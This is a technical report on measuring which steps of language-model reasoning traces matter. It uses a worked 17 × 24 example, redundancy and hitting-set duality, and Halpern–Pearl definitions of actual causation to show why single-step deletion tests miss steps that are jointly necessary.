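# Individually dispensable but jointly necessary steps in long reasoning traces

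## Reasoning traces and what deleting one step tests

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This reasoning trace can be well over a hundred sentences long. To find out which sentences matter, researchers often delete one, keep the rest, and check whether the answer changes. With long traces, sometimes no single deletion changes the answer, even though the model cannot answer the question without the trace.

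Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model got 2% of them right when it had to answer outright and 96% when it reasoned first, yet removing a single sentence of the reasoning changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deliberately selected problems where a model tends to need its trace, keeping only those it got wrong in at least four of five attempts without it. They still found that most steps could be removed.

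Theory also suggests that some tasks need the trace. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on "maximally serial" tasks (roughly, those where each stage cannot start until the one before it is finished), a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its trace. The theorem covers replacing the whole trace with text computed from the question alone, not deleting a single step.

### Traces, steps and forced answers

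DeepSeek's open model R1 writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its reply. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that its traces follow a regular pattern. The model defines the problem, breaks it down until it has a first solution, and then re-explores the problem or rechecks its work, often several times, before settling on an answer. OpenAI's earlier model o1 also reasoned at length, but OpenAI kept the traces hidden, which is one reason so many experiments use R1 and its smaller relatives.

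Traces repeat themselves so much because developers reward them for reaching the right answer and usually don't penalize length, so, as Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, one more check does not lower the model's reward. They also offer a proof that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal under such a reward. That claim is too strong, since a model that could detect when it had done enough could stop there without losing any reward, but a model that cannot detect this may catch an error by checking again. In one of their cases, R1 had to find *a* + *b*, given that the function log *x*² is defined for *x* < *a* or *x* > *b*. It reached the answer in the first step, then wrote 85 more, re-deriving the result and discussing whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked at what eight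 models wrote after their first candidate answer to mathematics problems. Over 90% of these further passes left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. Even so, models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on traces with more re-checking became more accurate, mainly because their first answers were right more often.

Testing the deletion of a step requires deciding what counts as a step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used sentences because they considered tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) less coherent and found that paragraphs often combine several steps. The traces they studied averaged 144 sentences. Zhai and colleagues used larger pieces. They split traces at paragraph breaks and before any sentence that opens with a word such as "Wait" or "Therefore", then merged every fragment shorter than 12 words into the piece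 before it. On a set of competition problems, the average number of steps per trace ranged from about twenty for one model to more than sixty for another.

If a step is deleted from a reasoning trace, the model may write it again. To prevent this, experimenters give the model the full or edited trace, followed by the marker that ends the thinking and a phrase such as "So the answer is", and record what it writes next. This forced answer shows what the model can work out from the trace without writing more reasoning, although the network may still do some unwritten computation before its first word. Because models sample their words with some randomness, Nikankin and colleagues draw five forced answers and require four to be right.

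### A trace with four steps

Take the question 17 × 24 and this trace:

- s1: 17 × 20 = 340
- s2: 17 × 4 = 68
- s3: 17 × 25 = 425
- s4: 24 is one less than 25, so take away one 17

The first two steps split 24 into 20 and 4. The last two overshoot to 25 and come back. No step states the answer, 408, and this matters, because a reader could copy such a step and ignore everything else. (Nikankin and colleagues strip answer-stating steps out of real traces for the same reason.)

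A real model may well produce the right answer without any of the steps, so this example uses an idealised reader instead. The reader can add and subtract but cannot multiply, even by repeated addition, and it uses no shortcut that the steps don't state. It therefore answers 408 if it has s1 and s2 (340 + 68 = 408) or s3 and s4 (425 − 17 = 408), and fails otherwise.

### Deleting, corrupting and resampling

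*ICE* (2026) uses the simplest form of deletion, which removes one step, joins the others, and asks the model for the answer again. If s1 is deleted from the example, the model still has s3 and s4, so the answer stays 408. *ICE* also uses the opposite operation, which shows the model only a chosen subset of the steps.

Truncation is easy to confuse with deletion. Zhai and colleagues use both, but their main measure comes from truncation. They find the shortest opening stretch of a trace from which the model gives the right forced answer, and count everything after it as redundant. In the example, that stretch is s1 and s2, so half the trace counts as redundant. Truncation cannot show that s1 and s2 could have been removed instead, because it never removes an early step while keeping a later one.

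Corruption leaves the step in place but makes it false. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a version of this when traces averaged four sentences. They had a language model write a mistake into one step, then let the model under test regenerate the rest. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead shift the numbers in a step by small random amounts and force an answer without letting the model rewrite anything. Suppose s1 now reads "17 × 20 = 350". The reader has one route to 418 and another to 408, and its description doesn't determine which answer it will give. Corruption adds a false statement as well as removing a true one, so if the answer changes, the model may have followed the error without having needed the truth. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or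 it may have noticed the conflict and used the other route.

Resampling discards a step and everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace just before a sentence, have the model generate 100 new continuations, and keep those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the final answers with those the model reaches when the original sentence stays. Resampling from s3 in the example also discards s4, and the model may never produce 25. Resampling therefore measures the effect of writing a step, including everything it led to, while deletion measures the effect of removing one step from a finished trace.

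The content of a removed sentence often reappears later in the trace, which complicates deletion tests. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed before its content stops reappearing. They also found that sentences written by hand or taken from another trace influenced a model's decisions less, and less reliably, than sentences the model had produced in context. Deletion calls for caution too, because a trace with a sentence missing is also text that the model might never have written.

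Deletion still has a clear advantage over substitution when several steps are removed at once. Paraphrases, filler and deliberate errors all add content of their own, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that when many steps are replaced, it becomes hard to attribute a changed answer to the loss of the original steps.

### Every deletion in the example

Four steps allow sixteen deletions, counting the empty one.

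| Steps deleted | Steps left | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | s1, s2, s3, s4 | 408 |
| s1 | s2, s3, s4 | 408 |
| s2 | s1, s3, s4 | 408 |
| s3 | s1, s2, s4 | 408 |
| s4 | s1, s2, s3 | 408 |
| s1, s2 | s3, s4 | 408 |
| s3, s4 | s1, s2 | 408 |
| s1, s3 | s2, s4 | fails |
| s1, s4 | s2, s3 | fails |
| s2, s3 | s1, s4 | fails |
| s2, s4 | s1, s3 | fails |
| s1, s2, s3 | s4 | fails |
| s1, s2, s4 | s3 | fails |
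| s1, s3, s4 | s2 | fails |
| s2, s3, s4 | s1 | fails |
| all four | none | fails |

None of the four single deletions changes the answer. Four of the six pairs do, and so does every triple.

A *minimal sufficient set* is a set of steps that preserves the answer on its own, but no longer does if any step is removed from it. The example has two, {s1, s2} and {s3, s4}. A *minimal breaking set* is a set of steps whose joint deletion changes the answer, while deleting only some of them does not. In the example, these are the four failing pairs, each with one step from each route. Deleting any three steps also changes the answer, but every triple contains a failing pair, so no triple is minimal.

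A *redundancy set* is a minimal breaking set with at least two members, each of which is dispensable alone, though the members are not dispensable together. All four failing pairs are redundancy sets. If the trace had ended after s2, {s1} and {s2} would each be a minimal breaking set with a single member. Single-step deletion would find both, and there would be no redundancy set.

The "core reasoning subsequence" that Nikankin and colleagues search for is close to a minimal sufficient set, but the model must also assign the shortened text a reasonably high probability. Before the search, they trim each trace to its shortest sufficient opening, partly because a full trace may contain several subsequences that each suffice. This makes sense for finding a single coherent path, but it would cut the example down to s1 and s2 and remove the redundancy that this report is about.

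These sets depend on how the trace is split into steps. If s1 and s2 count as one step and s3 and s4 as another, only one redundancy set remains. The 12-word rule of Zhai and colleagues would merge the whole example into one step, and deleting that step would break the answer. They varied the threshold from 6 to 24 words on one model's traces and found that their redundancy figure barely changed, but they were testing truncation, not single-step deletion.

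### From "no step is needed" to "the steps are not needed"

In the example, deleting any single step leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting all of them together changes it. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the single deletions that all the steps can be removed at once. The mistake is obvious when stated this way, but it is much easier to make when the evidence is a long list of single deletions that didn't change the answer.

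Basu and Chakraborty come close to it with Kimi-K2.5. They class its mathematical reasoning as "scaffolding" and conclude: "The structure helps; the content doesn't." The idealised reader would be classed the same way. It always fails without the trace, always succeeds with it, and still succeeds when any single step is removed, yet it uses only the content of the steps. Kimi-K2.5 may be different. Shown one sentence of its reasoning, it recovered its answer about 91% of the time. Perhaps nearly every sentence carried enough content, or perhaps any text that looked like reasoning would have worked. Single-step deletion cannot distinguish these two explanations.

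Basu and Chakraborty concede that a model with redundant routes would look decorative under their test. They reply that if a trace holds *k* independent routes, each enough by itself, then deleting one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so the share of necessary steps is at most 1/*k*. It follows that *k* is at most one divided by that share. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, the share was 0.1%, and they infer at least a thousand routes, which would be absurd. But a thousand is the maximum the inequality allows, and they treat it as the minimum. Two routes are enough to bring the share down to zero, as the table shows.

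The field's vocabulary makes this mistake easier to make. Zhao and colleagues call steps with little measured effect "decorative", though they guard against the worst of the problem by also testing each step with its neighbours corrupted. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, call steps "epiphenomenal" when they come after the answer has settled and do not change its probability. In the example, the forced answer is already 408 after s2, and adding s3 and s4 does not change it, so by that standard s3 and s4 are epiphenomenal. Without s1, however, the answer depends on both. Both terms imply that a step did not cause the answer, but on some accounts of actual causation an event can be a cause even when the outcome would have occurred without it.

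Sometimes the steps really do have no effect on the answer. If the idealised reader is replaced with a model that has memorised 17 × 24 = 408, the answer is 408 in every row of the table. The two readers give the same answers in the four single-deletion rows and differ only when steps are deleted jointly.

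## Which sets of steps break an answer, and why

In the 17 × 24 trace, every pair whose deletion breaks the answer contains one step from each route. The same pattern holds for longer traces if the reader is *monotone*, meaning that giving it more steps never breaks the answer. The idealised reader is monotone. For any monotone reader, deleting a set of steps breaks the answer exactly when that set contains at least one step from every minimal sufficient set.

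### The proof

Let *N* be the set of all steps in the trace and *D* the set of deleted steps, so the reader sees *N* \ *D*. A set of steps is sufficient if the reader gives the original answer when shown only that set.

Suppose first that *D* shares no steps with some minimal sufficient set *M*. Removing *D* then leaves all of *M*, which is enough for the reader to reach the answer. Because the reader is monotone, the other remaining steps cannot change this, so removing *D* does not break the answer.

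If the answer survives the removal of *D*, the remaining steps are sufficient. Among the sufficient sets they contain, one with the fewest steps has no smaller sufficient set inside it, so it is a minimal sufficient set. It contains only remaining steps, so it shares none with *D*.

The answer therefore survives exactly when *D* misses at least one minimal sufficient set, which proves the claim.

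A *hitting set* shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The minimal breaking sets are the hitting sets that would stop being hitting sets if any member were removed. In the example, a hitting set must include s1 or s2 from {s1, s2}, and s3 or s4 from {s3, s4}. Choosing one from each gives {s1, s3}, {s1, s4}, {s2, s3} and {s2, s4}, the four redundancy sets. The smallest sets that share a member with all four of these pairs are the original {s1, s2} and {s3, s4}.

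Longer routes give many more redundancy sets. If a 15-step trace contains three separate routes of five steps each, deleting any single step or any of the 105 pairs leaves the answer intact. Of the 455 triples, deleting any of the 125 that include one step from each route breaks the answer.

Reliability engineers have used this duality for decades. In their terms, a path set is a set of components that keeps a system running, and a cut set is one whose failure stops it. *A measure of the importance of roads* (2021) credits the classical theory, in which each component either works or doesn't, to Birnbaum and co-authors in 1961. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) taught the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to find both kinds of set.

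*Structure functions and minimal path sets* (Marichal, 2014) includes an example with the same structure as the 17 × 24 trace. The example is a system of four components with minimal path sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Marichal counts four cut sets with two components and none with one. If the components fail in random order, the system stops at the second failure with probability 2/3 and at the third with probability 1/3. The same probabilities apply to when the answer breaks if someone deletes the trace's four steps in random order.

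*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the same duality for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It relates minimal sets of input features that guarantee a prediction to minimal sets whose change could alter it. The proof needs no assumption about the classifier, because a set of features counts as sufficient only if the prediction holds for every value of the other features. Fixing more features therefore can't undo the guarantee. When a language model reads a trace, adding steps to a sufficient set could change the answer, so the proof above has to assume monotonicity.

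### When a step is irrelevant

A step is irrelevant if deleting it never changes the answer, no matter which other steps are missing. For a monotone reader, the irrelevant steps are exactly those in no minimal sufficient set. If a step is in some minimal sufficient set *M*, deleting it breaks the answer when the reader is given only *M*. If it is in none, every sufficient set that contains it also contains a minimal sufficient set without it, so deleting it doesn't change the answer.

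Deleting a single step cannot show that the step is irrelevant. A step is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, but by the duality, deleting it alone breaks the answer only if it belongs to every such set. In the 17 × 24 trace, each of the four steps belongs to exactly one of the two minimal sufficient sets, so all four are relevant even though any one of them can be deleted without breaking the answer. Nikankin and colleagues note that intervening on a single step often has no measurable effect, and give this as a reason for working with whole subsets.

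*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states a corollary for classifiers that carries over to reasoning steps. Any step in a minimal sufficient set *M* is also in some minimal breaking set. Deleting that step and everything outside *M* breaks the answer, because the rest of *M* is not sufficient. Any minimal breaking set within that deletion must include the step, because otherwise *M* would still be intact. So a relevant step either breaks the answer when deleted alone or belongs to a redundancy set.

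One well-chosen comparison is enough to prove that a step is relevant, but proving that it is irrelevant requires, in the worst case, trying every combination of the other steps. A trace of 144 sentences, the average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, has about 10⁴³ such combinations.

Finding one minimal sufficient set does not show that the remaining steps are irrelevant. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) search for small sufficient subsets by deleting one step after another for as long as the answer holds. On the 17 × 24 trace, this kind of search deletes s1 and s2 and keeps the other two steps if it starts from the front, but keeps s1 and s2 if it starts from the back. Chowdhury and Manocha accept that the result need not be unique, and warn that duplicate steps can each score low even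 though the group supports the answer.

Labels based on reading the trace can have the same problem. *ATTNPO* (2026), which presents a method for more efficient reasoning, includes instructions for labelling steps as redundant or necessary. Under these instructions, deriving a correct answer again by another method usually counts as redundant. As with truncation, s3 and s4 would count as redundant only because they come second.

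### Copies, alternative routes and accumulated evidence

Steps can be dispensable alone but necessary together for at least three reasons, and each gives a different pattern of sets.

The simplest source of redundancy is copying. Suppose a trace computes 17 × 24 with the steps "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and then "to confirm, 17 × 4 = 68". The answer requires the first step and at least one of the other two, so the minimal breaking sets are the first step alone and the two copies together. Adding more copies enlarges the second set but doesn't create another, because a deletion has to remove every copy to break the answer.

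Alternative routes to an answer need not have any matching steps. In the 17 × 24 trace, the step "17 × 25 = 425" repeats nothing in the first route, so a search for duplicate sentences would not find it.

Real traces mix the two. Zhai and colleagues describe a 141-step trace by R1. The first step sets up a count by inclusion–exclusion (adding overlapping groups and subtracting the overlaps), and their judge rated that step sufficient. The other 140 steps include a retry of the same method with different events, a check on a smaller case and several rounds of checking "one more time".

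In the third shape, no step settles the question, but each makes the answer more likely. This is easiest to describe in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. Log-odds of 0 mean even chances. Suppose a reader judging a claim starts at −1, each of five steps adds 0.6, and the reader answers "true" whenever the total is above 0.

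| Steps deleted | Log-odds | Probability of "true" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | true |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 | true |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | true |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | true |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.40 | false |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | false |

Deleting any three of the five steps leaves the answer intact, but deleting any four breaks it. The ten pairs of steps are therefore the minimal sufficient sets, and the five sets of four steps are the redundancy sets. The duality holds here too, because a deletion includes a step from every pair only if it leaves at most one step.

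In a plain chain, every step supplies something no other step does, so the only minimal sufficient set is the whole trace, and removing any one step breaks the answer. The first two steps of the 17 × 24 trace would form a chain if the trace ended there. But steps that build on each other don't always form a chain. If a later step reads "340 + 68 = 408", a reader can take the answer from it without seeing where 340 and 68 came from.

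If the experimenter can measure the probability the model assigns to the answer, deleting a single step reveals accumulated evidence even when the answer stays the same. In the table, the first deletion lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.80. Single-step deletion still doesn't reveal copies or alternative routes, at least with the idealised reader, which is just as certain with one route as with two. A real model might become more confident when it sees a result twice, in which case deleting one copy would also lower the probability, as it does with accumulated evidence.

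Showing the reader only one step helps with copies. The next table assumes that every step belongs to the named shape and that a chain or route has at least two steps. It also includes an irrelevant step for comparison.

| Shape | Delete one step | Probability after deleting one | Keep one step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | breaks | falls | fails |
| Copies | survives | unchanged | survives |
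| Alternative routes | survives | unchanged | fails |
| Accumulated evidence | survives | falls | fails |
| Irrelevant step | survives | unchanged | fails |

A step in an alternative route gives the same three results as an irrelevant step. Telling them apart requires deleting or keeping several steps at once.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel inside the networks. It sorts connections between internal components into AND gates (every input is necessary), OR gates (any input is enough) and ADDER gates (the inputs add up). It proves that corrupting parts of an intact network fully identifies AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while restoring parts of a corrupted network fully identifies OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. A chain of steps is like an AND gate, copies of a step are like an OR gate, and accumulated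 evidence is like an ADDER gate. Alternative routes are like an OR between ANDs, which is why neither deleting one step nor keeping only one step detects them.

Accumulated evidence could also explain a result from Basu and Chakraborty, who gave models synthetic tasks with either a single cue or conflicting cues, such as a review that calls the acting terrible and the story beautiful. With conflicting cues, the share of single deletions that changed the answer rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus. They conclude that conflicting cues elicit genuine reasoning, but a reader that weighs steps the same way in both kinds of task would show a similar rise. If three opposing steps worth −0.6 each join the five supporting ones, the total falls to 0.2, and deleting any supporting step now breaks the answer. Single-step deletion would then flag five steps out of eight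 instead of none out of five, although the reader gives each supporting step the same weight as before.

### When extra steps do harm

Those opposing steps already violate monotonicity, and so do ordinary mistakes. Consider this trace for 17 × 24:

- u1: 17 × 20 = 340
- u2: add 17 × 4 = 68
- u3: that makes only 23 seventeens, so add another 17
- u4: no, it made 24, so take 17 away again

A more literal reader, which carries out every instruction it sees, answers 408 when given the full trace. Deleting only the correction, u4, changes its answer to 425. Deleting both the correction and the error, u3, restores 408. Deleting only the error gives 391.

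Here single-step deletion errs in the opposite direction. Deleting any one of the four steps breaks the answer, so the trace looks like a plain chain, but deleting u3 and u4 together leaves the answer intact. A search that deletes one step at a time would therefore keep the whole trace. Chowdhury and Manocha note that such a search may miss a smaller set reachable only by changing several steps at once. With a monotone reader, if no single step can be removed from a sufficient set, no group of steps can be removed either. With other readers, removing a group sometimes works, so "minimal" has to mean that the set contains no smaller sufficient set.

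Real models aren't monotone either. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*) took 240 traces in which R1 or GPT-OSS-120B had reached a wrong answer to a competition problem. They cut each trace off after a failed attempt and had the model continue eight times, both with the attempt and without it. Deleting the attempt raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 14 percentage points. For the last failed attempt in R1's traces, the share rose from 10% to 24%. Replacing the attempt with a short summary helped less. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because all the traces had gone wrong and the models wrote new reasoning instead of giving forced answers.

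The harm an error does depends heavily on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put a mistake into one step of a correct trace by Gemma-2-9B, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. The model followed the mistake to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of hard reasoning tasks). In the rest it ignored or corrected the mistake. The mistakes on GSM8K were changed numbers and operations, while those on the other two were false statements. To check whether this explained the gap, Jia and Mu also tested false statements on GSM8K, which misled the model only 6.5% of the time, and numerical errors on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, which misled it 64.5% of the time. The literal reader is therefore a poor model of Gemma on easy word problems and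 a better one on harder tasks.

Failures of monotonicity can also show up in ordinary deletion data. Basu and Chakraborty had MiniMax-M2.5 judge a review containing the words "very, very slow". It wrote nine steps and answered "negative". Six of the steps were each enough alone to produce that answer. With a monotone reader, two such steps would make every single deletion harmless, since at least one would remain. Yet four of the nine single deletions changed the answer. Unless the answers varied between runs, some of the remaining steps must have made the model more likely to answer "positive".

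The second part of the proof doesn't use monotonicity, so half of the duality still holds. For any reader, deleting at least one step from every minimal sufficient set breaks the answer. The converse fails, because deleting u4 breaks the answer even though u4 is not in {u1, u2}, the only minimal sufficient set.

The full duality returns if a deletion counts as breaking the answer only when no further deletion restores it. If *D* contains no step from some minimal sufficient set, deleting everything else outside that set restores the answer. If *D* contains a step from every such set, so does any larger deletion, and the answer stays broken. By this stricter standard, deleting u1 breaks the answer and deleting u4 does not.

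If deleting a step changes the answer in even one comparison, that still proves the step is relevant. But a step's absence from every minimal sufficient set no longer proves that it is irrelevant, as u3 and u4 show. A redundancy set found by experiment is still a redundancy set for any reader, provided that the experimenter tested all its smaller subsets instead of inferring their results.

### When the answer varies

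A model may give different answers from the same steps, so "breaks" has to mean that the probability of the original answer falls below some cut-off. If adding steps never lowers this probability, the same proof works for any cut-off.

The sets can change with the cut-off, however. In the log-odds example, it takes four deletions to break the answer at a cut-off of 0.5 and two at 0.8. At 0.85, deleting any one step breaks the answer, so the same five steps look like a plain chain. With the idealised reader, copies and alternative routes give the same sets at every cut-off, because its probabilities are always 0 or 1.

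Basu and Chakraborty avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that the model always gives the same answer to the same text, as it should if it always picks its most probable next word. This removes the random variation but also hides gradual changes in the probability of an answer. In the log-odds example, the probability could fall from 0.88 to 0.55 without changing the recorded answer.

Estimating the probability from a few samples adds error. The four-out-of-five rule of Nikankin and colleagues corresponds to a cut-off of 0.8. If a subset gives the right answer with probability *p*, it passes with probability 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. A subset that gives the right answer 70% of the time passes 53% of tests, and one that gives it 90% of the time fails 8%. In a trace of 100 steps where deleting any one step leaves a 90% chance of the right answer, about eight steps would look necessary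 by chance. Most of those eight would pass a second test with fresh samples.

Chowdhury and Manocha also define a stricter kind of sufficiency, which requires the probabilities of all the possible answers to stay close to those from the full trace. Under this definition, an improvement can count as a failure. Suppose the full trace contains a doubtful step that lowers the probability of the answer from 95% to 70%. Deleting that step makes the model more confident in the same answer, but the remaining steps fail the test because 95% is too far from 70%.

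## When a dispensable step is still a cause: Halpern and Pearl's definition

Every step of the 17 × 24 trace is relevant, because the answer depends on it once certain other steps are gone. Whether each step is also a cause of the answer is a question of *actual causation*, which concerns whether a particular event brought about a particular outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates such claims from general ones like "smoking causes lung cancer". "s1 caused the answer 408" is a claim of actual causation because it is about one trace, unlike the general claim "re-checking makes models more accurate".

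### The but-for test

The usual legal test of causation, the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without the event. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748. The philosopher David Lewis formalised it in 1973, and Halpern and Pearl (2005) summarise his version in *Causes and Explanations*. On Lewis's account, an event causes an outcome if a chain of events links the two and each event in the chain depends on the one before it. Single-step deletion applies the but-for test to one step at a time.

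The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the effect. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match there too, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test, neither caused it. Lewis's chains don't help, because the last link must be something the fire depends on, and the fire depends on neither event. The four steps of the 17 × 24 trace are in the same position.

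### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

One solution is to ask whether the event was a necessary part of a sufficient condition for the outcome. In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie proposed the INUS condition: a cause is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the outcome. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar idea of Hart and Honoré's into the NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of events that all occurred. By either standard s1 is a cause of 408, because the set {s1, s2} is sufficient and s2 alone is not. With a monotone reader, the steps that pass the NESS test are exactly the relevant steps.

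Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Drinking poisoned tea is sufficient for death only if the victim isn't immune and nobody gives an antidote, and it is hard to see where the list should stop. Similarly, {s1, s2} is sufficient for 408 only if the question is still there and the reader can add.

Halpern's remedy puts this background into an explicit causal model. It also requires a set to be *strongly sufficient*, meaning that it stays sufficient whichever other actual events are added. For a monotone reader, every sufficient set is strongly sufficient. For the literal reader of the trace with a mistake and a correction, {u1, u2} is not strongly sufficient, because adding the mistake, u3, changes the answer to 425. Only the whole trace is strongly sufficient, and every step is necessary to it, so even the mistake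 counts as a cause of the right answer.

### Structural equations

A causal model consists of variables and *structural equations*, which give the value of each variable in terms of others. Some variables describe the background, which the model takes for granted. For the 17 × 24 trace, these cover the question, the phrase that forces an answer, and the experimenter's decision to show the full trace. Each step then gets a variable with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A final variable is 1 if the reader answers 408, and its equation is

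answer = (s1 ∧ s2) ∨ (s3 ∧ s4),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left, so changing the answer by some other means would not change the steps. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Deleting s1 is an intervention that sets s1 to 0, and the reader works from the remaining steps.

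Halpern and Pearl argue that their definition is not circular, even though it defines causes with a model that already contains causal information. The equations, they say, contain only general knowledge about what interventions would do, and the definition uses this knowledge to find the causes of a single event. For the trace, that knowledge is the table of sixteen deletions.

Under this definition, whether one event caused another always depends on the model. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a review for legal readers, Halpern (2014) notes that two closely related models can give different answers, and that the definition does not determine which model is better. He considers this an advantage because it directs the argument to how well each model describes the world.

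### The three conditions

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but let it run under a *contingency*, a setting of other variables. An event, or a conjunction of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some permitted contingency, the outcome depends on the event.
3. The event is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

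Without the third condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. The three versions of the definition differ in which contingencies the second condition allows.

The 2001 conference version of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* lets a contingency set other variables to any values, including ones they didn't actually have. For an event to be a cause of an outcome, some contingency must meet two requirements. First, the outcome would not have happened under the contingency if the event had not happened. Second, if the event does happen, the outcome must still happen under the contingency, even when any of the variables outside it return to their actual values. The second requirement rules out contingencies that interfere with the process by which the event led to the outcome.

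The 2005 version makes the second requirement stricter: the outcome must still occur under the whole contingency and under every part of it. An example by Hopkins and Pearl prompted the change. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In this case, A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot and C does. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B had fired and C had not.

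The 17 × 24 trace would have this structure if the model had written s1, s3 and s4 but never s2. It would have worked out 17 × 20, abandoned the split, and reached the answer by way of 25. Under the 2001 version, s1 is still a cause, because the answer would depend on it if s2 were present and s3 absent. Under the 2005 version it is not, because if s3 is removed and s2 is not added, the reader fails even with s1.

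In Halpern's 2015 version, a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. When the event still occurs, holding them there changes nothing, so the outcome also occurs and the extra requirement is unnecessary. Holding variables fixed matters only when removing the event would also change other variables, for instance by activating a backup.

### The example under each version

We can test whether s1 is a cause in the full trace by taking the contingency that s3 is absent. The reader then has s1, s2 and s4, and answers 408. Without s1, it has only s2 and s4, and fails. Restoring s3 while s1 is present never changes the answer, so the 2005 requirement also holds. Under both older versions of the definition, s1 is therefore a cause of 408 by itself, and by symmetry so is every other step.

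Under the 2015 version, no contingency may remove s3, because s3 was present. Deleting s1 therefore always leaves s3 and s4, and the answer stays 408, so s1 alone is not a cause. The conjunction "s1 and s3" is a cause, because deleting both changes the answer and deleting either alone does not. Likewise, in Halpern's treatment of the forest fire, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is *part of a cause*.

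| Version | Permitted contingencies | s1 | "s1 and s3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | any values; outcome must survive the whole contingency | cause | not a cause (not minimal) |
| 2005 | any values; outcome must survive every part of the contingency | cause | not a cause (not minimal) |
| 2015 | actual values only | part of a cause | cause |

### When causes and redundancy sets coincide

Under the 2015 version, the causes in the example are exactly the four redundancy sets. The same match holds for any trace in which each step is either present or absent and deleting one does not change the others, even if the reader is not monotone. In such a trace, holding a step at its actual value means not deleting it, so the second condition requires that deleting a set of steps together breaks the answer, and the third requires that deleting only some of them does not. These two conditions define a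 minimal breaking set, which is either a single but-for cause or a redundancy set.

Given the same assumptions, the 2005 version identifies the same steps, but counts each one as a cause by itself. Suppose it counts a step *s* as a cause when a set *D* is absent. Then deleting all or part of *D* leaves the answer intact, but deleting *D* and *s* together breaks it. *D* and *s* combined must therefore contain a minimal set whose deletion breaks the answer, and that set must include *s*, because deleting steps from *D* alone doesn't break the answer. So *s* is part of a cause under the 2015 version.

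Halpern proves that, in all causal models, an event that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause by itself under both older versions. The proof uses the other members of the joint cause as the contingency. For "s1 and s3", this means that when s3 is absent, the answer depends on s1. Otherwise the answer would fail without s3 even with s1 present, so s3 would be a cause alone and the pair would not be minimal. Halpern also proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, so every step that single-step deletion flags is a cause under any of them.

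For a monotone reader, four conditions on a step are equivalent: it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, it passes the NESS test, it is a cause under the two older versions of the definition, and it is part of a cause under the newest. These conditions are not all equivalent for the literal reader, because u3 and u4 are but-for causes but belong to no minimal sufficient set.

The assumption that steps are independent describes how the experimenter edits a finished trace, not how the model wrote it. Suppose a trace consists of s1, s2 and then s5, which is "340 + 68 = 408". A reader of the finished text needs either s5 or both s1 and s2, so the redundancy sets are {s1, s5} and {s2, s5}, and each of the three steps is part of a cause.

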